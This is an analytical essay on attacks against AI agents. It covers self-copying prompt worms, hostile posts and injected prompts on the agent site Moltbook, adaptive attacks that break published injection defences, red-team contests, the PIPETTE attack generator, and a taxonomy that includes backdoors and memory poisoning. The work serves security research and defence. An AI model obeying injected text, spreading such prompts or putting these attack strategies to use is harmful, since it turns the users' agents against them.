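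Cohen and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their finding before publication. Google classified it as intended behaviour on 30 January 2024, although its AI red team later asked to meet the researchers, according to the first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024).

Other demonstrations followed. In October 2024 Lee and Tiwari introduced "prompt infection", in which hostile instructions pass from agent to agent within one system (*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025)). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists a third worm, dated December 2025, that targets coding assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms spreading across different agent platforms in controlled research environments.

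Indirect prompt injection is the root cause of all these attacks. The delivery route is new, and so is the way one victim's agent goes on to attack the next victim.

People also use "AI worm" for malware that uses its own language model to work out how to break into other computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that was tested in a contained virtual network, where it used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. This kind of worm can infect computers that don't use AI, so preventing prompt injection would not stop it.

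### Moltbook's open database

Agents interacted in large numbers outside the laboratory in late January 2026, on a website called Moltbook. The site resembles Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post. It soon claimed to have 1.5 million agents.

The security company Wiz looked at the site and found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data: login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. The database had no rules limiting what each visitor could see. Wiz contacted the site on the evening of 31 January, and its operators closed the last hole about three hours later.

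This was an ordinary failure that would have exposed a forum for people in the same way. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports another ordinary failure. It searched Moltbook's content for telltale patterns and found leaked cloud keys, login tokens and passwords.

The database flaw let outsiders rewrite any post, as Wiz confirmed by editing one. This was worse because the readers were agents. On a human forum, a rewritten post would mislead people, but on Moltbook it could put instructions in front of thousands of agents under a trusted account's name. Some of those agents could do real damage by following them, since software such as OpenClaw lets an agent open files on its owner's computer, install skills and run commands. Wiz reported no case of anyone else rewriting posts.

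A reviewer could have found this flaw without knowing anything about worms, by asking who could write to the text that the agents read.

### What the agents were exposed to

People could reach Moltbook's agents without exploiting the database flaw, because anyone could post through an agent's account. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and flagged 18.28% as harmful.

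That figure is less alarming when broken down. About 70% of the flagged posts were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery and appeals to fear, and 10a Labs warns that its classifier may have put too many posts in it. Explicitly malicious posts, which a security specialist also reviewed, made up 1.48% of the total, which is still 3,378 posts. They included requests for credentials, commands to run on the owner's computer, and offers of free model access that would have let a stranger read everything the agent sent.

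Many of the posts also came from very few people. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by the same operator, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. More than a quarter of them contained an injected prompt meant to make other agents follow and upvote accounts.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Social engineering, meaning persuasion and deception that also work on people, accounted for 31.9% of the attacks it identified, and prompt injection for 3.7%. The two are hard to separate when the target is a language model, because the same text may be both a persuasive false story and a disguised command.

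Neither set of counts measures how many agents obeyed the hostile text. 10a Labs says it measured exposure and did not try to measure compromise. The evidence from Moltbook therefore confirms that outsiders will put hostile text where many agents can read it, but not that such text spreads from agent to agent.

### Which forecasts have come true

The research of early 2024 came more than a year before A2A and almost two years before Moltbook, so here the warning preceded wide use of the capability. Its record so far is mixed:

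| Prediction or assumption in 2024 | Evidence outside the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Companies will connect many agents to one another | Yes, through shared protocols and sites such as Moltbook |
| Outsiders will put hostile text where many agents read it | Yes, on Moltbook |
| Many agents will act on that text | Not measured on Moltbook |
| The text will copy itself from agent to agent | No confirmed outbreak among the cases described here |
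| One attack will reach nearly every agent in a network | None among the cases described here |

In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues predicted that worms of this kind would appear in real products and cause significant harm in the next few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years". Three years from March 2024 have not quite passed, so it is too early to call the timing wrong. They also hoped their warning would prevent this, which makes the forecast hard to score, because it would look mistaken if developers acted on the warning and succeeded.

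Low deployment plausibly explains the lack of outbreaks. Cohen and colleagues noted in early 2024 that few networks of such applications existed. Many more agents can now exchange messages, but an email worm spreads without human help only if assistants both save incoming mail automatically and send messages that nobody has checked. It is unclear how many assistants do both. Moltbook had many agents, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of their interaction was reciprocal, whereas the agents in Gu and colleagues' simulation talked constantly in pairs.

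Attackers also have little to gain. Morris-II sends the stolen details to the victim's correspondents, not to the attacker, so its main effect is embarrassment. Zscaler caught criminals trying a simpler way to make money, which was to ask coding agents for $3.

Better defences may have helped, since newer models resist injected instructions more often, but nothing on Moltbook tested this. Near-total infection is the prediction most likely to be wrong, because real networks contain many different models, and a text that works on one may fail on the next. But Gu and colleagues presented their simulation as a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to read it as a forecast for every network.

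### The cost of false alarms

Moltbook also caused a scare that seems to have been largely unfounded. Agents there appeared to be founding religions, discussing their own consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent".

Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and that the site couldn't tell an agent from a person running a script. Fortune (2026) remarked that this alone could undermine the mythos around the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human influence from automatic activity. None of the viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and the share of anti-human content fell about sevenfold after the site restarted, which suggests that people had been sustaining it. The evidence on timing and ownership makes it hard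 to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the religions and economies as spontaneous.

InternetUA's *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* (2026) recounts a similar panic in 2017. Facebook researchers had only adjusted an experiment, but the press reported that the company had shut down chatbots that invented a secret language.

Such scares use up attention that real faults need. During Moltbook's first days, the urgent problem was a database setting.

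False alarms are also a problem when a warning is built into software. Cohen and colleagues designed a filter that looks for text copied from a model's input to its output. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Suppose one message in 10,000 carried a worm. The filter would catch it but also flag about 150 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be genuine, and users might soon learn to ignore them.

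A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if each one does little harm and missing a real attack does a lot. Holding 150 emails for a few minutes may be worth it to stop an outbreak. Delaying a product by six months for each of 150 imagined attacks would not be, and a company warned of all 150 would have no way to tell which warning to act on first.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating when a warning applies, as Cohen and colleagues did. Their worm threatens an application only if the application accepts messages from outside, automatically adds them to its store, exchanges messages with other copies of itself, and uses the store to write those messages. A developer can check these four conditions in an afternoon and ignore this warning if the product fails even one.

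Even rough estimates of likelihood and damage also help because, unlike a general warning that agents are dangerous, they can be shown to be wrong and corrected. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives such estimates for the malware kind of worm. It calls all of them highly uncertain, because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, and the experts disagreed about which policies would best reduce the risk.

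## Testing for attacks that nobody has described

A review on paper covers only what the reviewer already knows the system can do. A red team attacks the system itself and sees how it responds, so it can stumble on behaviour that a paper review would miss. Red teams could discover new classes of attack this way, but in practice they mostly find more examples of the classes they already know.

### Why testers find known attacks

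A red team needs a rule, written beforehand, for deciding whether an attack has worked. AgentDojo, a test bed in which agents handle email, payments and travel bookings, has a list of harmful tasks and a program that checks whether the agent carried one out. An attack that achieves anything else counts as a failure.

Such a rule can miss other damage. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiment with planted memories, a score that counted only installations of the outdated package would have missed GPT-5.2's different mistake. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the whole system before and after each attempt and having a person review any unexpected change.

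Testers also habitually begin with attacks they have seen before because those are the quickest to try, and when one works they try it elsewhere. A team with a deadline has little reason to spend a week on an idea that may lead nowhere.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of existing attacks. This lets developers compare successive versions of a product, but a defence can stop every attack in the set and still fail against a slightly different one.

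*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used adaptive attackers, both programs and people, that changed their approach based on how the defence responded. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

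Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt to help the model tell them apart, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, did better than the other filters but still failed 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, to check whether the outside text alone produces the same actions. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given its design.

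These figures don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. An attacker who sends one email and never sees the result is in a much weaker position.

An adaptive test can also be too weak. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar search hijacked MetaSecAlign on only 12.5% of tasks. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and it hijacked the same agent on just 17.5% of tasks when the agent lacked MetaSecAlign's training. The low rate is therefore little evidence that the defence works. A developer who reports an adaptive test should also report how well the same attacker did against an undefended agent.

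An attack can also beat a defence without being a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues compared models with and without the prompt-based defences and saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded.

### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it combines the efforts of a crowd and compares them with one program, but variety is part of the reason to use a crowd.

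A larger public competition shows roughly how much work this takes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer control, and the attacker had to change what the agent did without alerting the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

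The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so some attacks depend on the quirks of one model. The number of successes doesn't show how many different ideas the participants had. Because the organisers chose indirect prompt injection as the subject, even the most original entry belonged to a known class.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack Atlas, its browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. Before settling on an attack, the model could try it on a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the attack and try again. This gave it an advantage over outsiders, because the record included reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers.

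According to OpenAI, most earlier automated tools had produced simple failures, such as a single unwanted action, but this one could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI did not publish how many it found or how much time the human testers had, so the two methods are hard to compare. The finding is compatible with the result of the contest two months earlier, because people and programs may each find attacks that the other misses.

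### Insiders, outsiders and the timing of tests

A company's own testers can start before release, look inside the model and get a flaw fixed quickly. But they may share the designers' assumptions. An outside company, for example, reported poisoned tool descriptions in MCP. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence try to break it by hand themselves, then make it easy for others to try.

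Outsiders can also test models before release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest to attack 22 models, several of which were not yet public. The organisers hid the models' names and ran the contest in four weekly waves, each with new harmful behaviours and new agent capabilities. Adding capabilities in stages can help testers find new attacks, because they can concentrate on what the latest addition makes possible.

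A single test before release soon goes out of date. TNW's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found that 931 changed in six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24. At first none of its tools could destroy data, but later four could.

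Adding defences also changes a system. He and colleagues point out that their method attacks the original agent once and then trains it to resist, so the method can't reveal a weakness that appears only in the trained version. Some organisers now test repeatedly. The competition with 464 participants belongs to a series that began in late 2025 and had rounds in June, July and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

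### The same attack thousands of times

Developers often collect the attacks that a red team finds and train the agent to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports an experiment in which training on a bigger collection made the agent less safe.

*PIPETTE* ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of the model on each collection, then tested them on 40 different tasks with three attacks left out of the training. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and trained with both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour.

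He and colleagues suspected that the tools kept rewording the same few attacks. Both tools were supposed to encourage variety, but they measured it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues therefore built a measure based on how an attack works.

A language model first writes a short explanation of how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software turns the explanations into lists of numbers and finds 32 recurring strategies among them. To check a new attack, it looks for the mix of known strategies that comes closest to the new explanation:

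$$\hat{\gamma}=\arg\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1$$

$x$ represents the new explanation, $D$ contains the known strategies and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each. The first term is small when the weighted mix of strategies matches the explanation well. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, favours mixes of only a few strategies. Another language model then rates how fully the strategies with the largest weights account for the attack. This rating is the Explainability Score, which is near 1 for a known strategy in new words and near 0 for a strategy missing from the collection.

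The researchers used the score to see how well each tool's collection accounted for a separate set of published attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's stopped rising early and sometimes fell. He and colleagues then built their own tool, PIPETTE, and gave it a bonus of

$$r=\Phi\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and ES is the Explainability Score. The bonus is therefore largest for a working attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy. PIPETTE's collections scored about 0.60 and 0.77.

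The table gives the hijack rate for the most successful of the three test attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
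| Llama-8B, fine-tuning on examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer from both models, yet agents trained on its attacks did worse in three of the four rows. This is limited evidence because each of the 40 tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between the two tools is eight tasks in the first row and only one or two in the others. The experiment also compares agents trained on different collections of attacks, so it doesn't show that training made any agent easier to hijack.

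It also doesn't show that a large collection is harmful. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three for both models (8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B) and gave the best result in every row. Since it was also the most varied, the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. Still, their explanation is plausible, and it gives customers a good reason to ask how many different strategies a company's "thousands of attacks" contain.

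PIPETTE receives its bonus only when an attack hijacks the agent through text the agent reads. It can therefore find new strategies for indirect prompt injection, but its search does not cover attacks like the forged click in Claude for Chrome, which needed no hostile text.

### How to tell a new class from a new instance

OpenAI's automated attacker found what the company called "a new class of prompt-injection attacks". In the published example, an email made the agent send a resignation letter. The strategy may have been new, but the root cause was familiar, since the agent obeyed text written by a stranger.

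A tester can check whether an attack belongs to a new class by imagining a complete fix for the nearest known class and asking whether the attack would still work. For prompt injection, a complete fix would be a model that never treats an outsider's text as an instruction. If the attack would still work, the tester repeats the question for other known classes. The attack belongs to a new class only if it would work despite every one of these fixes.

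| Attack | Would it survive a complete fix for the nearest known class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goodside's translation example (2022) | Yes. Keeping commands and data apart in a database does nothing for a model that reads both as one text | New class |
| Email that makes an agent resign for its user | No. The agent would ignore the email's instructions | Prompt injection |
| Email that copies itself between assistants | No. The first assistant would not copy it | Prompt injection, with a new way to spread |
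| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Yes, but an old fix for websites, checking who made a request, would stop it | Cross-site request forgery |
| False fact planted in an agent's memory | Yes, but checking the data's source and accuracy would stop it | Data poisoning |

The test's result depends on which older classes the tester knows. Someone who had never heard of cross-site request forgery might have mistaken the forged click for a new class. The result can also depend on how broadly the tester defines the fix. For example, a malicious skill would still work after a fix that blocks only outsiders' instructions, because the user chose to install it. Under that narrow definition, the skill looks like an ordinary malicious program written in English.

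A description of a new class should also help people find the weakness elsewhere. Branch and colleagues' paper, which treated prompt injection as an adversarial example, did not do this.

### Eight classes or one flaw

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on agents on a much larger scale. They screened 186 sources published up to July 2026, kept 98 and identified 284 separate attacks. They counted two attacks as one if the only differences were in wording, target model, aim or harm, and as separate if the cause or the part of the system attacked differed materially, or if a difference in access, delivery or timing made the process different. They then assigned each attack to one of eight classes.

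| Class | What decides membership | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent takes data for instructions | 57 |
| Tools, MCP and actions | The attacker manipulates a tool's interface | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack needs stored text | 34 |
| Multi-agent attacks | The attack needs agents to interact | 18 |
| Backdoors | A trigger activates hidden behaviour | 19 |
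| Computer use and coding agents | The attack exploits how such agents carry out actions | 24 |
| Skills and supply chain | The attack needs a reusable component, such as a skill | 51 |
| Goals, tasks and planning | The attacker alters the agent's goal or plan | 11 |

Truong-Le and colleagues complain that common terms in the field mix up how an attack arrives, why it works and what harm it does. They record these separately for each attack and say they assign its class by cause. But several of their classes depend on where the attack happens. An outsider's instruction could go into any of the first four classes, depending on whether the attack needs a web page, a tool description, a memory or another agent. Those four classes hold 179 of the 284 attacks. Some of the 179, such as planted false facts, work without any instruction, but sorting strictly by root cause would put many of the others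 into one class.

Even the number 284 depends on judgement about what counts as a separate attack. Two people first went through the sources independently, and one listed 280 attacks while the other listed 251. Only 164 of their 367 different entries appeared on both lists. They agreed fairly well on how to classify attacks, choosing the same class for 79% of the shared entries that both had classified.

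The eight classes still help people choose defences. The review matched attacks with proposed safeguards in 660 pairs. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairs, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32. Merging every class into "prompt injection" would hide these gaps.

At the other extreme, TNW argues that four pieces of research from July 2026 expose a single flaw in what surrounds the model. But the four look different when sorted by route, cause and effect.

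| Finding | Route | Root cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | The software doesn't check who made a request | The agent reads private data |
| False memory | An email | The agent obeys a stranger and saves the text | Later sessions go wrong |
| Poisoned open-weight model | A downloaded model | Somebody tampered with the training data | The model writes code with a hidden security hole |
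| Changing connectors | An update by the connector's supplier | The user's approval covers tools that didn't exist when it was given | The agent gains powers that nobody reviewed |

If we sort these by root cause, they are four separate problems, all known before 2026. If we sort them by route, two or three classes could count as new, because attackers couldn't use an agent's memory or connectors until agents had them. If we sort them by effect, none are new, because theft and sabotage are much older than AI. The number of new classes in July 2026 was therefore anywhere from none to three.

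TNW argues that the cases share a single flaw because "in each case the model behaves". That is wrong for the poisoned model, which writes the insecure code itself, and doubtful for the false memory, where the model followed a stranger's instructions. The broad grouping may help persuade a company to spend money on the software around its agents, but it is of little use to a tester, because "what surrounds the model" could mean almost anything.

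Willison's *The Summer of Johann* covers a series of reports on flaws that Johann Rehberger found in many AI products. It is easier to argue that these flaws share a single cause, because every attack began by exposing a model to untrusted content. Testers can use this narrower claim by looking for the places where a product exposes its model to such content.

### Whether AI systems can find new classes

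In 2026, AI systems became good at finding security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer project curl, told Michigan Public (2026) that the improvement became noticeable early in the year. In February, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reported flaws in one of the internet's most important encryption libraries. The security company Forescout used AI models to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi, including one that its own analysts had missed in an earlier manual review. Forescout also notes that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

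This is original research, because nobody had reported those flaws before. But a new flaw can belong to a known class. For example, a model that finds a new buffer overflow has found something valuable, but buffer overflows have been known since 1972.

The "HTTP/2 Bomb", an attack on web servers that the firm Calif discovered with OpenAI's Codex, comes closer to being a new class. According to *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades*, by the security company Radware, the model connected techniques that were about ten years old and that people had not combined. Radware concludes that AI can be dangerous without inventing new categories of flaw. That is true, and a new combination can do more harm than a new class, but fixing the old weaknesses would also stop the combination.

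Statistics can't settle the question either. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 flaws found by AI with 1,654 that attackers had turned into working exploits in 2026. Flaws that corrupt a program's memory were six times as common among the AI-found flaws as among the exploited ones. The comparison shows that AI finds a different mix of known kinds, but it can't reveal a new kind because it sorts every flaw into existing categories.

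Models do well on known classes partly because they can check their own work. If a program crashes or reveals a secret, that confirms the model has found a flaw. A commenter on Schneier's post argued that guided searches tend to find familiar types of flaw, while purely random inputs can turn up a flaw that is the only member of its class. Even then, somebody has to realise that the odd result has a general cause.

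None of these reports describes an attempt to make a model recognise a new class of vulnerability, so the lack of a success in them doesn't show that models can't do it. Models already connect old techniques that people had kept apart, and recognising a class requires a similar step from one odd result to a general cause.

A fair test would be hard to arrange. Asking a current model to foresee prompt injection from the documentation of GPT-3 would prove nothing, because the model's training data describes the attack. Testers would need a class of attack that became public after the model's training cutoff. They could then give the model only the design of an affected product, ask what could go wrong, and count the false alarms as well as the correct answer. New classes are so rare that testers might wait years for enough cases to judge the results.

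## How research incentives delay foresight

People are more likely to look for a new class of attack if they would gain from finding one. Researchers need publications and companies need products to sell, and work that meets those needs may never uncover a new class. Such incentives may have delayed the discovery of prompt injection. Alternatively, researchers may have had no reason to think of the attack until models could follow instructions.

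### Small changes to a classifier's input

Before 2022, much of the research on attacks against language software belonged to a field called adversarial natural language processing, or adversarial NLP. A researcher took a text that a classifier labelled correctly, such as a film review, and looked for a small change that would make the classifier label it wrongly. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) gives the usual limit on the change as

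$$\mathcal{G}(x,\tilde{x})\leq\epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one, $\mathcal{G}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. The attack succeeds if the label changes although the meaning has not.

Researchers took this idea from work on images, where tiny pixel changes can fool a classifier without a person noticing. People notice changed words more easily, so researchers working on text tried to preserve meaning and grammar instead. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), recommended attacks that readers could not perceive and that left meaning and grammar intact. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) still described attacks as subtle changes, about two months before Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI.

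The limit is meant to rule out word changes that alter the correct label. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. A fixed limit also lets researchers compare scores. They could invent a better way to search for word changes, run it on the same datasets as everyone else and publish a higher success rate. *TextAttack* (2020) made this easier with a toolkit of 16 published attacks, each split into a goal, a set of constraints, a type of change and a search method. A researcher could improve one part and reuse the rest.

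An injected instruction meets these standards poorly. It adds a whole sentence that any reader can see, and it may be meant to give the model a different task rather than to cause a wrong label. Anyone who found one would probably have had to argue that it belonged in the field.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came closer to prompt injection than most. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards an output the attacker has chosen, whatever text the attacker attaches it to. The researchers looked for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that solves

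$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},f(t_{adv};t))\right]$$

Here $t$ is an ordinary text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives that output, and the search minimises the average loss over many texts. The search needed the model's gradients, which indicate how replacing each token would affect the loss.

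Wallace and colleagues found that adding three unrelated words to positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other triggers made a reading comprehension model give the attacker's answer to nearly half of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Another trigger, found using a small version of GPT-2, made the model write racist text and also worked on a version about three times the size.

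Wallace and colleagues also described an attacker who alters a web page so that a search engine or home assistant gives its user a malicious answer. The attacker, the page and the user have the same roles in indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described three and a half years later. Wallace and colleagues also found that when they changed only the attacker's answer within a trigger, it still worked between 40% and 50% of the time. They suggested that future research look for triggers that were grammatical, worked anywhere in the input and caused errors in unrelated tasks. A plain English instruction to a 2022 model could meet all three criteria.

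*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) was a more modest next step in this line of work. It reported triggers that looked natural to human readers, but the targets were still classifiers, and the researchers stressed that they had not attacked any real-world system. That was a responsible choice, but it left them without a product whose inputs they could trace.

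### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a shared benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*, from attacks of this kind. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard test of language understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. When human annotators checked the automatically generated examples, at least four out of five agreed with the original label on only about 10% of them. The other 90% had changed the meaning or confused people as well as models, so many earlier success rates were probably too high.

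The finished benchmark, AdvGLUE, had 4,978 test items and was hard for the models of the time. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks but 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues hoped their work would lead to stealthier attacks that preserved meaning better.

AdvGLUE discarded word-level attacks that altered more than 15% of an example's words, a limit that allows three changes in a 20-word review. It would not have excluded an injected sentence for its length alone, because it also included attacks that added irrelevant text, such as random web addresses. But it kept only automatically generated attacks that fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, neither of which follows instructions. It would therefore probably have excluded a plain command, even if that command would have worked on GPT-3.

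### Critics of the rules

Some researchers had objected to these rules for years. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed defences for image classifiers and found well over fifty papers that used the same standard rules. They argued that most of these papers dealt with "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and works every time.

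They proposed a wider range of rules and found a realistic example for every one except the strictest.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that gets past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | An advert that makes a home voice assistant buy something |
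| Any input that carries certain content | A spam email |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The voice assistant example closely resembles indirect prompt injection, because an outsider's content makes the device use its owner's authority. But Gilmer and colleagues assumed that attackers succeed by causing a labelling error. They added that these games might be missing something important about the system's security if an attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, and prompt injection turned out to be one.

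They thought the rules were popular because measurable rules make follow-up research easy. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the standard limit as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones, but mostly they did not. The team tested the best available defence for images of handwritten digits by changing only the background, so that a person could still read each digit. The defence failed every time. Goodfellow still argued in a footnote that research on small changes was useful basic science and might help security later.

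Researchers who studied text made similar complaints. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found that simple rules of thumb did well on TextAttack's benchmark tasks with far fewer queries than elaborate search methods used. It concluded that the tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research. In October 2022, a month after prompt injection got its name, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) urged researchers who claimed a security purpose to test their attacks on security tasks and consider what real attackers want.

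*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 80% used benchmarks and 20% tested real systems. Sixty-three per cent used images, and 27% never mentioned costs to the attacker or defender.

They also looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a company that detects phishing pages. In July 2022 its system had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly blurred, cropped or stretched a logo, or left out the company's name. Nobody can prove from an image how it was made, but none of these tricks required knowledge of gradients.

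Apruzzese and colleagues give strong evidence about what researchers studied, but weaker evidence about whether the rules delayed the discovery of prompt injection. They considered each paper legitimate on its own, and they saw a growing number of attacks that bypassed the model or succeeded even when it gave the right answer. But the definitions changed slowly. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still called imperceptibility necessary nine months after Goodside's examples, and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* kept the same kind of limit in 2025. Some of these researchers may just have been studying how robust classifiers are, which remains a reasonable subject.

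### A trick that looks too simple to publish

Machine learning papers usually offer a new method, and a sentence telling a model to ignore its instructions hardly looks like one. A researcher who saw it work in 2021 might have taken it for an amusing quirk. This would explain why prompt injection became famous through a demonstration on Twitter and got its name on a blog. It might also explain why Branch and colleagues reported measurements of text similarity alongside their finding, which made their paper look more like conventional work on adversarial examples.

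However, there is little direct evidence for this. Direct evidence would be a record of papers about plain-English attacks that reviewers rejected before September 2022, or of researchers who noticed the attack and decided not to write it up. Several simple ideas did get published. Berger and colleagues mainly found that simple methods were good enough, and EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, accepted Chen and colleagues' paper with an attack based on simple rules. Perez and Ribeiro published measurements of the plain-English attack only about two months after it got its name.

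Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls that the company thought prompt injection was so simple and effective that it decided not to share its exact methods. In this case, the only one with a first-hand account, simplicity delayed publication because the finders thought the attack was dangerous, not because they thought it was trivial.

Social media may even have shortened the gap. Branch and colleagues' paper was public a week before Goodside's posts, but the posts made developers notice. Anyone could understand the posts at a glance and try the trick themselves.

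### Two research communities

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the supplier, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a July 2025 study by Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 to see whether researchers who attack and defend language models do the same.

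None of the 80 papers declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that somebody might misuse the work, and some researchers said their work carried no risk. In 36% of cases there was no usable code, so other defenders would have had to rebuild an attack before testing their own systems against it.

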